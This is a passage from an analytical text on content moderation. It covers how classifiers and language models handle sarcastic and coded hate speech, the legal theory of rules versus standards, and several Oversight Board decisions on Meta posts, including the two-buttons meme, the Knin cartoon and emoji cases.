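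The team trained four classifiers on two existing Turkish hate speech collections. They also tested GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, giving each a definition of hate speech but no examples. The figures in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| System | Literal hate missed | Sarcastic hate missed | Harmless literal entries flagged | Harmless sarcastic entries flagged |
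|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained classifiers | 18–35% | 60–71% | 9–20% | 9–27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 18% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 24% | 42% | 60% |

All four trained classifiers missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic hateful entries, often ones with mock praise or an implied threat, as one would expect from models that learn offensive vocabulary. The language models caught most of these entries but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm. Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that the language models often mistook sarcastic political criticism for hate.

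Sarcasm was not the only reason for the over-flagging, since both language models also flagged many harmless literal entries on the same subjects. The prompt also mentioned hostility toward individuals, while the annotators counted only hostility toward groups. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better but may also make different mistakes. GPT-5.4, for example, missed most of the sarcastic Chinese replies that Kang and colleagues generated, although those came from a model trained to evade detection. It would therefore be a mistake to make every language model more lenient toward sarcasm.

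### How much context helps

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, tried giving models some of the missing information. They labeled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, about half of them toxic, and ran four language models on them twice. The second time, the prompt included a short, manually written description of the video each comment appeared under.

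| Model | Toxic comments missed, without description | With description | Harmless comments flagged, without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 20.9% | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8% | 30.8% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 21.5% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.3% | 37.4% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

Adding a description of the video helped every model catch more toxic comments, but also made every model flag more harmless ones. All four models missed "Why did they elect a sick person?" without the description, and flagged it when told that the video showed a politician struggling through an interview. But GPT-3.5 and Gemini also used the description to flag a harmless joke that a footballer deserved the status of a war veteran for a foul that had stopped a counter-attack.

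GPT-4.1 caught 254 more toxic comments and raised 19 more false alarms. But on a site where only one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same error rates would mean about eight more false alarms for each additional toxic comment caught.

The experiment covers toxic comments of all kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sarcasm. The only context it tested was a description of the video. The models didn't see the other comments or anything the commenter had written before, and the description could omit what a comment was about. In one video, a TikTok celebrity threw money on the street, but several commenters made fun of his hair, which the description didn't mention. The models misjudged some of those comments.

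Handwritten descriptions are also too slow for a large platform. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes background for each post and a classifier receives both. The background sometimes caused new errors. One post warned people that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right online movement, would ruin their lives. The classifier passed the post when it was given no background, but flagged it when a long explanation of what groypers believe was added. In other cases, the classifier missed hate that it had caught without the background, whose neutral tone may have made the post look like mere description.

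Background about a topic helps a classifier identify what a post refers to, but not which side the writer is on. In the fence example, the man's earlier posts would show his view, but an encyclopedia entry about refugees would not.

### Irony as a deliberate cover

Some writers don't want readers to know whether they are joking. According to Poe's law, an internet adage from 2005, readers can't reliably tell a parody of an extreme view from a sincere statement of it without a clear signal from the author. Extremists can take advantage of this. In 2017 HuffPost published a leaked style guide in which the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, told contributors that outsiders should be unable to tell whether the site was joking.

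This differs from the Christmas tweet about the Roma camp, which used friendly words to express a violent meaning. A Daily Stormer writer can use openly hateful words and rely on the possibility that he is joking to excuse them. Sympathizers take the message seriously, newcomers can laugh at it without feeling that they have agreed to anything, and anyone who objects seems humorless. As with a dog whistle, the writer can claim an innocent interpretation, but he does so by denying that he meant words that everyone can see are hateful.

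A toxicity classifier would easily flag many such posts because they use explicitly offensive words. If the platform's rules protect satire, a moderator then has the harder task of deciding whether a post qualifies.

### The "two buttons" meme

Facebook faced that decision in December 2020, when an American user posted a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating character has to choose between two buttons. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." A thinking-face emoji preceded the picture.

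One moderator considered the post hate speech, and another considered it cruel and insensitive. Facebook removed it. On appeal, the company decided it was hate speech because the second button called Armenians terrorists. The first button broke no rule, since Facebook's ban on denying genocide covered only the Holocaust.

The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which overturned the removal in its *“Two buttons” meme* decision (2021). Facebook's rules already let people repeat someone else's hate speech to condemn it if they "clearly indicate their intent". Facebook argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two statements. The majority thought the meaning was clear because people generally use this cartoon to expose a contradiction, the flag showed whose contradiction it was, and the Turkish government's position on the genocide was public knowledge. The emoji,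 which people often use sarcastically, supported this interpretation.

The majority recognized that the user was echoing the Turkish government's statements, in Sperber and Wilson's sense, to mock it for holding both positions at once. Facebook had judged the statement on one button as if the user meant it. Removing the post to protect Armenians would have silenced criticism made on their behalf.

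A minority of the Board thought the user might have agreed with the statements. They argued that satire can be ambiguous as long as its target is clear, and that the user should make the intent explicit when the satire isn't obvious. They also noted that the user hadn't explained the joke properly. In the appeal, the user had said only that the comment was meant to point out "the irony of a particular historical event". The majority replied that satire loses some of its effect if people have to announce it.

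The case also revealed that Facebook had an exception for satire that it had left out of its public rules. The company had dropped a broader exception for humor because moderators couldn't apply a definition of "funny" to large volumes of posts. Meta's *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023) still gives the company's original reason for the removal, that it bans hate speech "even in the context of satire". The Board told Facebook to publish the exception and to give moderators time to consult colleagues with local knowledge. Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its ‘Satire Exception’ for Moderating Content* reported that the company agreed to add the exception to its public rules.

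### Applying a satire exception without guessing intent

Facebook defined satire as the use of irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity "with the intent to expose or critique people, behaviors, or opinions". Read literally, this definition requires moderators to judge a writer's intent. Readers in *iSarcasm* often failed to do this, even though the people who wrote the tweets had no reason to mislead anyone.

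The minority's solution would avoid the guess by requiring users to declare that a post is satire, but such a declaration is easy to fake. A Daily Stormer contributor could write "satire" under every post. The requirement would also lead to the removal of a cartoon whose artist left off the label because she trusted her readers to recognize the satire.

The majority's reasoning suggests that a platform could instead ask whether a well-informed reader would think the post attributes the hateful statement to someone else and criticizes it. Although the majority wrote about the user's intent, all its evidence was available to such a reader: the format of the cartoon, the flag, the emoji and the history. A moderator can answer this question without knowing the writer's private thoughts, and can give reasons that another moderator can check. Under this test, the "two buttons" post stays up, while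 a bare slur followed by "just kidding" comes down because it doesn't attribute the slur to anyone else.

This test replaces a guess about the writer with a judgment about readers, but the Board's own members still disagreed, even with the same facts and plenty of time. The test also protects anyone who learns to imitate the visible signs. A bigot could post the same cartoon because he enjoys seeing both statements in print, and it would stay up. That may be acceptable, since readers would see the same criticism of the Turkish government whoever had posted it. But it means that the exception protects a kind of post regardless of the poster's intent, even though the rule's wording depends on intent.

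Facebook's moderators would also need the knowledge that the Board had. The second moderator to see the cartoon soon contradicted the first, and the Board doubted that contractors had enough time or support to assess satire. One of its remedies was to let users supply the missing context. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals*, the company committed to letting people state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception. This could have helped someone whose joke depended on a local event the moderator had never heard of. When a post's meaning really is uncertain, the reviewer gets a statement of intent but has no way to check it.

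## How a post can obey the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose

A moderator can understand an insult and still find that no rule forbids it. Detailed moderation rules usually list conditions, and a post breaks such a rule only if it meets all of them. For example, Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies* defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of protected characteristics. In late 2024 Meta listed ten of these characteristics, including race, disability, religious affiliation and caste. More detailed guidance specifies what counts as an attack.

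### A rule as a list of conditions

Suppose a town's online forum adopts a simpler version. A post *x* breaks the rule, V(*x*), if it is about people (P), identifies its target by a protected characteristic (G) and makes a comparison to animals or disease (A):

V(*x*) = P(*x*) ∧ G(*x*) ∧ A(*x*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a post complies as soon as one condition fails.

| Post | About people | Protected characteristic | Listed attack | Breaks the rule |
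|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Methodists are vermin." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Methodism is a plague on this town." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Everyone who parks on Chapel Street on Sunday mornings is vermin." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Funny how things go missing whenever the Methodists are in town." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "We Methodists are vermin around a cake stall." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

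The first four posts express much the same hostility, but only "Methodists are vermin" breaks the rule. The Methodist minister wrote the cake stall post after the summer fair. It is harmless but meets all three conditions, so a moderator who applies the rule literally has to remove it.

Lawyers call a rule under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose covers, and over-inclusive if it catches cases that its purpose doesn't. The forum's rule is both, and fixing one fault tends to worsen the other. An exemption for people talking about their own group would spare the minister, but hostile posters could claim it too by writing "we Methodists". A ban on comparing religions to diseases would catch the post about Methodism, but it would also catch a former member who makes that comparison in a bitter account of why she left.

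The new wording changes the correct label, at least under the rule, whereas a perturbation attack is supposed to leave it unchanged. A classifier that applied the forum's rule perfectly would pass all three hostile variants. An evaluator would count no errors when scoring it against the rule, but three false negatives when scoring it against the harm to Methodists.

### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that logic alone can't settle the doubtful cases, so someone has to decide them in light of what the rule ought to achieve.

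The American legal scholar Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a working World War II truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it's hard to believe whoever wrote the rule wanted to keep it out. Fuller thought even the car is an easy case only because everyone already has some idea of what the rule is for.

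Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations, under which the police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. On a literal reading, the judge must fine the passenger and release the man with the pillow, so the law is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Like the forum user who attacked Methodism, the man with the pillow has obeyed the wording of the rule while defeating its purpose.

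Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, argues that Fuller's example works only because the rule's language is clear rather than vague. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. The truck is a problem because it is obviously a vehicle, yet applying the rule to it seems wrong. Schauer also cites real cases, including *Riggs v. Palmer*, decided in New York in 1889. A young man who had murdered his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit.

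The words were already clear, so clearer drafting would not have helped there. The judges had to choose between the wording and the result. Legal theorists still disagree about how to make that choice. Most seem to side with Hart, but a reviewer for Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, switched from Hart's side to Fuller's while reading Schauer's essay.

### Why Facebook replaced standards with rules

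Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, while Montana's former requirement to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" manner was a standard. A standard states its purpose more or less directly and leaves the details to whoever applies it. This makes it difficult to obey the wording of a standard while defeating its purpose, because a driver can't comply with "drive reasonably" while driving unreasonably.

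Standards are expensive to apply, however. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. In symbols, if a rule costs *R* to write and *r* to apply to each post, and a standard costs *S* and *s*, the rule is cheaper once the number of posts exceeds

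(*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule takes 500 hours to write and a standard takes 20, but a moderator needs half a minute per post with the rule and two minutes with the standard. The rule saves time overall once moderators have reviewed more than 19,200 posts. By 2018, Facebook's reviewers were handling more than two million pieces of content a day. The calculation leaves out the time spent rewriting the rule whenever users find a gap in it, but at that volume a company can rewrite the rule many times and still save time.

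Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle a rule's details from how many details it has. Lawmakers can write in as many exceptions as they can foresee, so a rule need not be crude. YouTube's rules grew by adding exceptions. In 2007 its moderators removed a video of four men beating another man in a cell because they took it for gratuitous violence. Journalists and protesters then explained that an Egyptian activist had posted it to expose police abuse, and YouTube restored the video and added an exception.

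Facebook started with something close to a standard. Charlotte Willner, an early moderator, recalled that she was mostly trained to take down whatever made her feel bad. The written guidance was a one-page list of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. In 2009 her husband, Dave Willner, drafted detailed rules of about 15,000 words, and the internal document later grew to more than 80 pages.

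By then Facebook had far more posts to review, and its users were no longer mostly American college students. It had also begun to outsource moderation through its new Dublin office and later set up a team in Hyderabad, so its reviewers no longer shared a background with each other or with most users. Dave Willner doubted that even forty college students would agree on what to remove if he told them to delete all racist speech. He wanted every reviewer to reach the same decision about a post, so he removed words that called for a value judgment from the rules. As he put it, a company can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, but it can tell them to delete photos with orange hats. Concrete rules like this are also much easier to teach to new reviewers.

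Jud Hoffman's policy team at Facebook defined a credible threat by four details: time, place, method and target. Moderators removed a post if it specified any three of them. This let moderators agree on whether a post met the test even if they disagreed about how frightening it was, but a frightening post with only two of the details did not meet it.

Facebook's approach to bullying had the opposite fault of being over-inclusive. Moderators couldn't see the history between two people, so they generally removed a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and they didn't like it. Hoffman was sure that people exploited this. An over-inclusive rule lets malicious users get other people's harmless posts removed.

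Reviewers were not fully consistent even with detailed rules. In a November 2018 note, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. He said the vast majority of these mistakes were errors in enforcing the finer points of the rules. Adding an exception to make a rule fit its purpose better also gives reviewers another detail to get wrong.

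### Ideas, questions, disclaimers and true stories

For *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023) collected posts from Gab, Twitter and Facebook. Some ways of keeping within the wording of a hate speech rule recur in these posts. The team did not sort the posts by these methods, and Gab had few rules to comply with, but the examples show how posts can be worded to stay within such a rule.

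One way is to attack a belief instead of the people who hold it. Facebook's early rules allowed "I hate Islam" but not "I hate Muslims". In 2012 Facebook applied this distinction to *Innocence of Muslims*, a video that showed Muslims burning the homes of Egyptian Christians and portrayed Muhammad as a womanizer and a bully. The video caused outrage and violence in several countries. Hoffman, Willner and their team watched it for statements against Muslims as people, found none that broke the rule, and left it up.

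The gap is deliberate, because without it a platform would have to remove much ordinary criticism of religion. Meta has since narrowed it. Its *Hateful conduct* policy bans attacks on ideas, practices and beliefs when the attacks are likely to contribute to discrimination, intimidation or imminent physical harm against the people who hold them. But Meta enforces this rule only when it has additional information or context, so a reviewer who sees only the post will usually have to leave it up.

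Other writers phrase their message as a question. A 2017 Facebook post asked readers whether they had noticed that Islam was growing stronger, and added that even the "girl next door" was joining the jihad. A question asserts nothing, so a rule against false or hateful claims may not apply to it, although readers still get the message. Moderators can't simply treat such questions as claims, because people also ask about religion and crime sincerely.

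A disclaimer can help a post comply with the wording of a rule by weakening a generalization. One Gab user called young Black men a danger to society, then conceded that some were fine but said that nobody could know which. A rule against claims about all members of a group might allow the post because of this disclaimer, but the disclaimer makes the accusation worse because it encourages readers to fear every young Black man they meet.

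Selective reporting is the hardest of these methods to write a rule against, because every statement may be true. A widely shared Gab post reported that a Sudanese migrant had killed a mother at a church in Tennessee, and complained that the media were silent. The killing was real. Suppose a town has 500 burglaries in a year and refugees commit ten of them. A page that reports only those ten will give its readers a badly distorted picture, even if every report is accurate. No single post breaks a rule, and a classifier that scores posts one at a time cannot detect what the page leaves out.

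### Fear speech

Many of these posts are fear speech, which Saha and colleagues define as expression aimed at instilling existential fear of a group because of its race, religion or a similar attribute. In one typical post, the writer describes hundreds of South Americans marching through Mexico toward the US border, calls them a threat to national security, and asks what the military is for if it can't stop an invading force. The post contains no slur or insult and reads as an argument about border policy, which it partly is.

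To compare fear speech with hate speech, the team had people label about 10,000 posts from Gab, and a post could be labeled as both. The team then trained a BERT-based model on these labels and applied it to posts from October 2016 to July 2018. It classified about 400,000 posts as fear speech and 700,000 as hate speech. "Ordinary users" in the table are people whose posts the model never classified as either.

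| Measure on Gab | Fear speech | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity score from Perspective | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Average reposts per post | 5 | 3 |
| Share of those reposts made by ordinary users | 6% | 3% |
| Average number of posts shared by each of 179 active ordinary users | 1.10 | 0.28 |
| Pairs in which most judges found it more believable | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

Saha and colleagues exaggerate when they describe fear speech as having "almost zero toxic content". Its average Perspective score was 0.51, which is not low, and some of their examples contain slurs. But posts in the same sample that were neither fearful nor hateful averaged 0.47, so Perspective's scores barely distinguished them from fear speech.

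The most persuasive evidence on reach comes from the 179 ordinary users, who all followed at least one heavy poster of fear speech and one of hate speech. Fear speech made up a smaller share of the posts from accounts they followed (1.5%, compared with 2% for hate speech), but they shared it almost four times as often. The 479 heaviest posters of fear speech also had more followers than the 483 heaviest posters of hate speech. This is weaker evidence about fear speech itself, because it made up only 4% of what those 479 people posted, and their followers may have followed them for their other posts.

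All the figures that rely on the model are approximate. The people who labeled the posts often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30), and experts who later checked the model's labels found only a little over 70% of them correct.

The team also ran the model on platforms with stricter rules. It labeled some 400,000 of about 4.1 million tweets as fear speech and 31,000 as hate speech. On Facebook, it labeled about 10,000 of 191,666 posts from white supremacist pages as fear speech and only 196 as hate speech. Saha and colleagues conclude that the companies were removing hate speech while fear speech stayed up. That is plausible, but the method exaggerates the contrast. The team found the tweets by searching for keywords from fear speech topics, and on both platforms it set a confidence threshold of 0.9 for hate speech but only 0.7 for fear speech.

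A ban on fear speech would be hard to write. *You are doomed! (2024)*, which studied Telegram messages from protest and extremist movements, uses a broader definition that covers the portrayal of "certain entities" as imminently harmful. A rule based on it could catch warnings about a government or a company, and even the narrower definition could cover many sincere arguments about immigration. Saha and colleagues doubt that platforms can ban fear speech outright, and suggest answering it with counter-arguments, fact-checking and public awareness campaigns.

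### Reducing the reach of borderline posts

In his 2018 note, Zuckerberg wrote that, according to Facebook's research, people engage more on average with content as it gets closer to breaking a rule, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. He wrote that this happened "no matter where we draw the lines", and that it applied to almost every category of content, including revealing photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. He gave no figures. The results from Gab fit the claim only loosely, because Gab had hardly any rules for posts to come close to breaking.

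If Zuckerberg was right, a stricter rule would not solve the problem, because the most popular posts would then gather just inside the new line. His remedy was to train models to recognize borderline content, and to show that content to fewer people the closer it came to the line. The reduction has to be large enough to cancel the extra engagement. For example, if posts at the line would otherwise get 50% more engagement than milder ones, Facebook must cut their distribution by more than a third to make them do worse than the milder posts. A gradual reduction has an advantage over a ban, because a writer can't keep the full audience by staying just inside the rule.

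One objection to reducing the reach of borderline posts is that it penalizes people who followed Facebook's rules. Zuckerberg acknowledged that borderline content doesn't violate the company's standards, so he proposed letting users turn the reduction off for their own feeds. People can't follow a rule if they don't know where it starts to apply, even if nobody has a right to a recommendation and Facebook has to rank posts somehow. Creators on Douyin disguise words like "first" partly because they can't see which videos the platform shows to fewer people. A model that recognizes borderline posts by their subject or vocabulary will also reduce the reach of people like Narendra, the sex educator, whose account Meta stopped recommending to new viewers.

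### The case for applying rules literally

Literal enforcement gives people notice of what they may post, though it has a bad reputation. In 2018, Facebook's head of content policy, Monika Bickert, told reporters that the company's public rules had once said little more than that it didn't allow bullying or hate speech. Users and outside experts kept asking where the lines were, and Facebook published its detailed definitions that year. Courts also care about notice. Hart noted that judges sometimes read a criminal statute literally because they think it fairer to use the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, even if this sacrifices other values. Montana's supreme court struck down the state's "reasonable and prudent" speed requirement in 1998 because it was too vague.

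Literal rules also make it more likely that two people who post the same thing get the same result. Willner had this in mind when he spoke of orange hats. If reviewers decide by the rule's purpose, the outcome depends more on who reviews the post.

Finally, applying rules literally limits the moderator's power, because people disagree about what a rule is for. Fuller mentions that the ban on vehicles could be meant to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot. A silent electric cart threatens only the second purpose, so a park keeper who enforces the purpose can choose the one that gives the answer he wants. Similarly, a moderator who dislikes criticism of religion could find that almost any of it defeats the purpose of a hate speech rule. *But Facebook's Not a Country* quotes David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who complained of "unstable, unpredictable,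 and unsafe environments for users". The remedy discussed there is human rights law, which also relies heavily on purposes, but the complaint applies to any system whose users can't predict its decisions.

Giving users notice of a rule also helps those who want to get around it. A literalist would answer that when users find a gap, the company should change the rule, as it already does, rather than ask reviewers to bend it. Bickert likewise said that Facebook had to keep its rules up to date because people would always find new ways around them. Changing the rule preserves notice and equal treatment, but it takes time, and the posts that revealed the gap have already done harm.

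A company can also publish a rule's purpose along with the rule. Each section of Meta's *Facebook Community Standards* opens with the policy's aims, followed by specific rules on what the company removes or restricts. When the two conflict, Meta sometimes allows a decision based on the spirit of the policy, but the at-scale reviewers who handle most posts cannot make one. Developers who give a language model both the aims and the rules have to decide whether the model may follow the aims when they conflict with the rules.

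## How Meta and its Oversight Board have decided between wording and purpose

Whether Meta judges a post by a rule's wording or by its purpose depends largely on who at the company reviews it. At-scale reviewers have the rationales and rules in the public Community Standards, plus more detailed internal guidance that is only partly public. In its *Knin cartoon* decision, the Oversight Board explains that Meta tells these reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, because it wants consistent decisions. A reviewer in doubt can escalate a post to specialized teams, which may consider intent, are better equipped to take account of context, and are the only ones allowed to set the wording aside.

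Meta's automated systems rank users' reports by how severe the violation seems, how widely the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, and they close many reports without human review. A user who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to Meta and then to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases to the Board. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations for changing the rules, not adopt them.

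These decisions are a rare source of detail, because the Board asks Meta written questions about how it handled each post. But the Board picks cases for the issues they raise, so the decisions can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes.

### The curtain and the flag

In April 2023 a Polish Facebook user posted a picture of a striped curtain in the blue, pink and white of the transgender flag. The text on it read "New technology. Curtains that hang themselves", and above that "spring cleaning", followed by a heart. The Oversight Board decided the case, *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, in January 2024. Linguists who advised the Board explained that the first phrase plays on hanging curtains and suicide by hanging, and that the second can mean getting rid of unwanted people. Other experts told the Board that curtains did not seem to be a recurring code for transgender people, so a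 glossary of known codes would not have helped, but a reader who recognized the flag could work out the meaning.

Eleven users reported the post, one of them twice. Meta's systems closed 10 of the 12 reports. The other two reached human reviewers. Both cited the policy on suicide and self-injury, and both reviewers found no violation. Three users then appealed. One appeal, again about suicide, reached a human reviewer, who also found no violation.

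No person reviewed any of the reports that called the post hate speech. The first report got low scores for severity and spread, and Meta's systems closed the later ones as duplicates. Merging duplicates saves work and keeps decisions consistent once someone has judged the first report, but nobody had judged this one.

Meta removed the post after the Board selected the case, but told the Board that leaving it up had been in line with "a strict application of our internal guidelines". Those guidelines treat an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept or institution, and Meta's hate speech policy protects only people. If the town forum's rule from the previous section were applied the same way, the post would not meet the condition that it be about people, just as "Methodism is a plague on this town" did not. It would meet the other two conditions, because the flag stands for a gender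 identity and the text supports death.

Meta's policy staff later decided that the joke did meet the missing condition, because concepts can't hang themselves and so the curtains had to stand for people. The Oversight Board agreed and added that the post had broken the rules even as they were written at the time. It also pointed to the user's profile, which said "I am a transphobe". That statement broke a separate rule against declaring intolerance of a protected group, and Meta's systems could have used it when they scored the reports.

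The guidance on flags explains only part of the failure. All three reviewers were handling reports about suicide, and Meta told the Board that its suicide policy covers encouraging suicide in a group as well as in one person. The reviewers may have taken the picture for a harmless joke about curtains, or looked for an individual victim and found none. Meta's statement of what its hate speech guidance would have required may not reflect what they were thinking.

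The Board recommended telling at-scale reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people even if the picture contains no human figure. Meta replied in *Polish Post Targeting Trans People* in March 2024 that it would assess the idea, but warned that treating flags as people without further clues could lead to the removal of legitimate speech. This risk is real, because if reviewers always took the flag to mean the people, they would read "This flag shouldn't exist" as saying that transgender people shouldn't exist, even when the writer merely prefers another design. But the curtain post contained further clues, and the Board had asked for the change only where a post also contains an attack that breaks the rules.

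Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a tracker that the company updated on August 7, 2026, lists this proposal under "No Further Action". Meta did carry out the Board's other recommendation in this case, by stating in its hate speech policy that it bans calls for a protected group's suicide. This statement makes the attack easier to recognize, but a reviewer still has to decide whether a flag stands for people.

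### Forty reviewers and the Pied Piper

The cartoon in the Knin case, which the Board decided in 2022, left out a different condition of the rule by never naming the ethnic Serbs it was about. In December 2021, a Facebook page that called itself a Croatian news portal posted an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*. In the video, rats take over the city of Knin and harass its people until a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads them into a tractor, which disappears, and everyone lives happily ever after. The video compares somebody to vermin, which Meta's internal guidance forbids.

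Croatian viewers had plenty of clues to the video's meaning. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the 1990s, until Croatian forces retook it in 1995. Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people still use tractors to taunt them. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer whose band became known for an anti-Serb war song. Comments under the video showed that viewers understood the message, and users reported it 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers still found no violation in about 40 separate decisions.

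Meta took three positions on the video. At first it agreed with its reviewers. In January 2022, after the Board had chosen the case, Meta's policy staff decided that the video violated the spirit of the hate speech policy but not the letter, and removed it. Later, while writing its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video had violated the letter all along. Only its reading of the policy had changed. It had assumed that the wording covered attacks on a group only if the post identified the group explicitly, but now thought it covered implied targets too. The Oversight Board agreed with the third position, since the policy bans attacks based on ethnicity and doesn't require the attacker to name the group.

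The video had already been removed by then, but whether it had violated the spirit or the letter of the policy still affected how similar videos would be handled. If it violated only the spirit, the 40 decisions were correct under the reviewers' instructions, and a similar cartoon would stay up until someone escalated it. If it violated the letter, the decisions were wrong, and Meta could prevent similar errors by correcting its guidance.

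The Board inferred from this record that reviewers had been looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. It seems not to have asked them, but the inference is reasonable. One Croatian speaker might have missed the references to Knin and the tractor, but it is unlikely that all of them did. The case is therefore good evidence that reviewers can understand a coded message and still allow it because of how they read the rule.

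None of the reviewers escalated the video. Meta encourages them to do so when in doubt or when content is "trending", but they had no clear threshold for what counts as trending. Once enough of them had passed the video, an automated system began rejecting new reports without another review, even though the extra complaints might have been a sign that something was wrong.

The Board recommended telling users and reviewers that implicit references to a protected group count whenever people would reasonably understand them. Meta accepted only part of this. *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon* explains that Meta would remove implicit hate speech only if someone escalated it and the company could reasonably understand the user's intent. It gives two examples of posts that could either be hateful or condemn hate. One is a picture of a neo-Nazi rally captioned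 "wow". The other shows Hitler with German children next to Angela Merkel with Syrian refugees, captioned "Germany then vs. Germany now".

In both examples, the writer's attitude is unclear, as it was in the "two buttons" case. The Knin video left no such doubt, because it presented the expulsion as a happy ending. It did not name its target, but the comments show that viewers recognized it anyway. Meta's examples are a good argument for caution when a post's attitude is unclear, but a weaker one for keeping at-scale reviewers from acting when the target is obvious but unnamed. Meta's solution also relies on escalation, which had failed in the Knin case.

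### Two posts with monkey emojis

The wording of Meta's rule covered the two posts in the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), decided on February 10. Meta's public policy gives comparisons between Black people and apes as an example of forbidden content, and its internal guidance says the monkey and banana emojis can be used to make them. Meta still left up both posts, which used emojis in this way.

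The first was a Brazilian Facebook video from May 2025 that used a scene from *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labeled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the video with a single monkey emoji. The second was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland in which the speaker condemned teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter hoped the situation would "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with all the monkeys, using emojis instead of the word "monkeys".

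Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian video as harmless and took no action on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify its language as English. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment. Meta did not prioritize the reports for human review, and when users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta later blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and misapplied guidance, among other things. It also found a routing fault that had assigned the Brazilian post to someone who didn't know Portuguese.

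The Oversight Board described both posts as algospeak, which is a loose use of the term because nothing in the decision shows that either user chose the emoji to get past a filter. The Brazilian caption mainly reinforced a comparison that the video had already made. But the Board's reasoning doesn't depend on the label. It inferred what the emojis meant from their context: the text about Brazilian players, the long history of monkey taunts in football, and the video about racism that the second user commented on.

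Blocking the monkey emoji would have been a poor alternative. The Board looked at the 150 public posts containing one that had drawn the most engagement on Facebook and Instagram over a year. In most of them, the emoji accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or pranks. In posts about Black people, some users used it as an insult, others used it to discuss racism, and some who appeared to be Black used it to joke about themselves.

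Meta said that its classifiers prioritize explicit violations to avoid removing harmless posts. Under changes made in January 2025, it also generally waits for a report before removing hateful content. Its language models did not help because Meta mainly uses them to recheck posts it has already flagged for removal.

The Board asked Meta to audit the data that trains its hateful conduct classifiers and to keep adding new hateful uses of emojis to that data in all languages. It also asked for better coordination against hateful campaigns whose posts don't name their targets, and for active monitoring of emojis around events such as the 2026 World Cup. It repeated an earlier request that Meta give users a chance to correct their own posts.

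In April 2026, Meta added its response to its page *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). It accepted the first and third recommendations and said it was already doing the second. Meta said that it generally updates its training data daily and that the data already includes hateful emojis. Where the Board had asked for detailed audit results, Meta said it would consider sharing "relevant insights" confidentially. Frequent updates may not help much if they also add reviewers' mistakes to the data, such as the decisions to allow these two posts.

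In August 2026, after the World Cup, Meta still listed the audit and the monitoring as in progress, but listed the chance for users to correct their posts as complete.

### Who may follow the spirit of the policy

Meta's "spirit of the policy" allowance formally lets the company put a policy's purpose above its wording. Meta can use it when the outcome of a strict reading would conflict with the policy's rationale and Meta's values. It applies to every Community Standard, and although it is called an allowance, Meta has used it to remove posts as well as to permit them.

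Only internal teams handling escalated content can grant an allowance. A narrow allowance covers a single post, while a scaled one covers every post that fits certain criteria. A scaled allowance is only a partial exception to literal enforcement, because a few people consider the rule's purpose once and at-scale reviewers then apply the allowance like any other instruction while it lasts.

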